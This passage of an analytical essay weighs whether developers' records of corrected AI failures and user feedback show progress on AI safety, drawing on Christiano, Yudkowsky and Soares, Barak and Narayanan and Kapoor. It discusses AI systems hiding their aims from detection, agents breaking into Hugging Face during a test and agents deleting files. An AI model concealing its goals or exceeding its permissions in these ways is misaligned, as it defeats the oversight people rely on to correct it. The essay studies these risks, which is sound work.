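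In the discussion below that post, Wentworth concedes that market pressure can work if a reasonable number of customers can recognise problems. By that standard, feedback should work well for code that crashes and badly for a contract summary that leaves out a clause the user has never read.

### Getting what is measured

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works best for goals people can measure easily and quickly. One of his examples contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. A police force can cut complaints by catching burglars or by making complaints harder to file, and someone who sees only the number of complaints can't tell which it did. An AI developer can likewise reduce reported failures without making failures less common, as Wentworth's software executive did with error messages.

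Christiano expects that people will notice this and improve their measures for a while. But as AI systems take over more of the economy, he thinks improving the measures will become too complicated for people to do by reasoning alone, and they will also need trial and error for that, using some other easily measured target. He also warns that there may never be one moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, particularly if people are getting richer in the meantime.

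In the second half of the essay, Christiano says he thinks society may not respond to the risk from AI until it has had a clear warning, and adds that if developers are good at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." A record of promptly corrected failures could then make everyone more confident even if the cause of a disaster remains.

This argument is hard to test. If many incidents and few incidents are both bad signs, no record could be reassuring. Christiano says only that the warnings may not come, which is reasonable. So far at least one has come, the break-in at Hugging Face.

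Defenders can reply to Christiano that studies of systems in use have since uncovered several harms that early feedback missed. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found false beliefs that users were happy with. An older case is a tool made by the medical records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

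The sepsis tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicted sepsis very well in the old records used for testing, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. It was much less useful for warning a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

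Doctors could notice the false alerts and no doubt complained about them. When the system missed a case, the doctor saw no alert, just as with a healthy patient, so someone had to compare the alerts with the patients' records to count the missed cases. The example is therefore a good argument for learning from deployed systems, but for missed cases it supports outside evaluation rather than user feedback. The same is true of the Claude study.

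This defence also has a weakness. Like a list of corrected failures, a list of hidden harms that researchers later discovered leaves out the harms they haven't discovered.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that learning from failure will stop working when it matters most in the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They distinguish between "before", when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it could do so if it tried. On their account, developers can test their safety methods only before, but the methods must work after, when a failure would leave nobody to try again.

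The two expand on this in an online supplement to the book, where they imagine that you are thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book's division is too sharp. AI systems have improved quickly but continuously, and he expects increasingly large accidents long before any system could kill everyone. In a review of the book quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier similarly argues that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance.

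In the comments on his post, Barak extends the story of Bob. He says there would in reality be many generations of Bobs, who would work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayors. For the book's scenario to happen, every one of them would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects many attempts at getting it right, with many visible failures along the way.

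His critics reply that AIs' ability to hide their aims may improve faster than researchers' ability to detect them. One critic asks readers to suppose that AIs above a certain level of capability can reliably conceal their aims, but only AIs well above that level could seize power. Researchers could then study only the less capable AIs that get caught, which might differ in important ways from those that don't.

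Suppose three successive models each attempt 1,000 deceptive actions a month, and the developer catches 900 by the first model, 600 by the second and 100 by the third. Recorded incidents fall by almost 90%, although each model attempts deception just as often as the last. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky names this difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who took banned drugs for years while passing his drug tests.

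In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that developers will face a first critical attempt and have to get it right. But he rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand; he argues that they can already study small-scale versions of the problem and test their methods on them. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats these two claims as one.

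Christiano is more pessimistic about companies' incentives. Engineers in most fields have to solve hard problems to make their products work. He thinks developers will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving this problem, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. If he is right, customer satisfaction is weak evidence of progress on it.

Barak has the stronger argument about whether present failures can teach anything, because the break-in at Hugging Face taught investigators a great deal even though it fell far short of catastrophe. But it also supports Barak's worry that people might see the failures and "explain away" what they mean. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the attack and let the evaluation continue.

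Barak's argument only partly supports relying on user feedback. Customers may well report an agent that deletes their files, and such deletions would be among the growing accidents he expects. But if an agent finishes the job while concealing something, customers have nothing to report. Finding that kind of failure depends on researchers looking for it, and he mentions such research when he explains why he is optimistic.

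Yudkowsky and Soares can't show from the record of corrected failures that its lessons won't apply to future systems. The dispute is about how much future systems will resemble present ones, and even a complete list of faults in present systems can't settle it.

### Whether keeping systems back would have taught more

Another defence is that developers would have learned even less by not releasing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of failures that look obvious in hindsight. Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, behaved very strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Nobody seems to have tested the image generator in Google's Gemini on historical figures before its release.

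Users noticed both problems quickly and posted examples. People using the products in ordinary ways found what professional testers had not, which is evidence that user feedback can catch faults that are obvious once someone triggers them.

Releasing a system also helps people find less conspicuous failures, but mainly by producing evidence for someone other than the users to examine. Researchers couldn't have studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude if Anthropic had never released it. Such studies need people to use the product, but they depend little on whether those people report anything.

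A developer can also release a system to a small group first, rather than to everyone or no one, and watch it more closely. This leaves a comparison group for measuring gradual effects. A system that is kept back can still cause harm, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during an internal test.

When flaws are discovered only after release, the people harmed are often not the people who benefit from the correction. Google could fix its image generator after some embarrassment, but the eventual ban on leaded gasoline did not help the children who had already grown up breathing lead.

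### Whether press attention makes the record look worse

The public record may also exaggerate how badly AI is going. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears took over public discussion of AI in September 2026, and that this seems to happen at least once a year. The triggers this time were the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's very public resignation.

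Someone who reads fifty articles about one break-in may well conclude that break-ins are common. Journalists are also more likely to cover a failure than its later fix. If a newspaper reports 20 failures in a year but only five of the fixes, its readers will see a fix rate of 25%, even if developers fixed 18 of the 20.

This reply is a fair correction to alarming headlines, but it doesn't make the developer's own record more complete, because the two distortions affect different failures. People can easily overestimate how often agents attack companies while underestimating how often a chatbot gives a plausible wrong answer about a medicine. The reply is a defence of developers' reputations and has little to do with whether user feedback works.

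### Whether society will have time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough for people to learn from its failures. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but companies still have to build products from them, and workers have to change their habits. Electric power took nearly 40 years to improve productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

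They add that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks.

Gradual adoption filters out systems whose users can tell that something is wrong, so it handles obvious faults like the robot's theft well. But a hiring tool that quietly rejects good applicants would pass its early trials and win wider use. Michigan's fraud system similarly impressed the agency that ran it.

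AI adoption has also been much faster in some areas than in others. Hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganise, but people can ask a chatbot about their marriage without reorganising anything, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. Gradual changes in belief are most likely in these personal conversations.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar difference themselves. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media, so they want governments and companies to gather evidence early instead of waiting for complaints.

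Slow adoption gives society time, but how much that helps depends on what society does with it. Leaded petrol was on sale for half a century before anyone convincingly measured its effects on children.

Kapoor and Narayanan limit the argument further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, who can use a new AI model without reorganising anything. They recommend countering misuse with resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began spreading across the internet, people responded with better patches, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites.

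In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Unlike any method of detection, it can reduce the harm from faults nobody has found. A company with good backups recovers its records even if the agent's developer never discovers why the agent deleted them. But resilience of this kind helps more with sudden damage than with gradual effects, because a backup cannot restore a friendship that ended on a chatbot's advice.

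Even on its own terms, the optimistic view holds only if the present trend continues. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless something interrupts that trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI made much the same assumption in its original case for iterative deployment.

### What a more informative record would contain

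A developer could make its record of fixes much better evidence by reporting, for each kind of failure, how many faults were found by users, by other methods, and by both. It could also report the share of planted failures that its searches caught and, for slow harms, how long it had been measuring them.

To support the claim about stronger systems, the developer would have to repeat these measurements for each new model. If its searches caught 70% of planted failures in three successive models, including new and subtler kinds in each, that would be some reason to expect the searches to work on a fourth. If the share caught fell from 70% to 40% to 15%, a shrinking list of incidents would be a reason to worry, even if the developer had fixed every incident on it.
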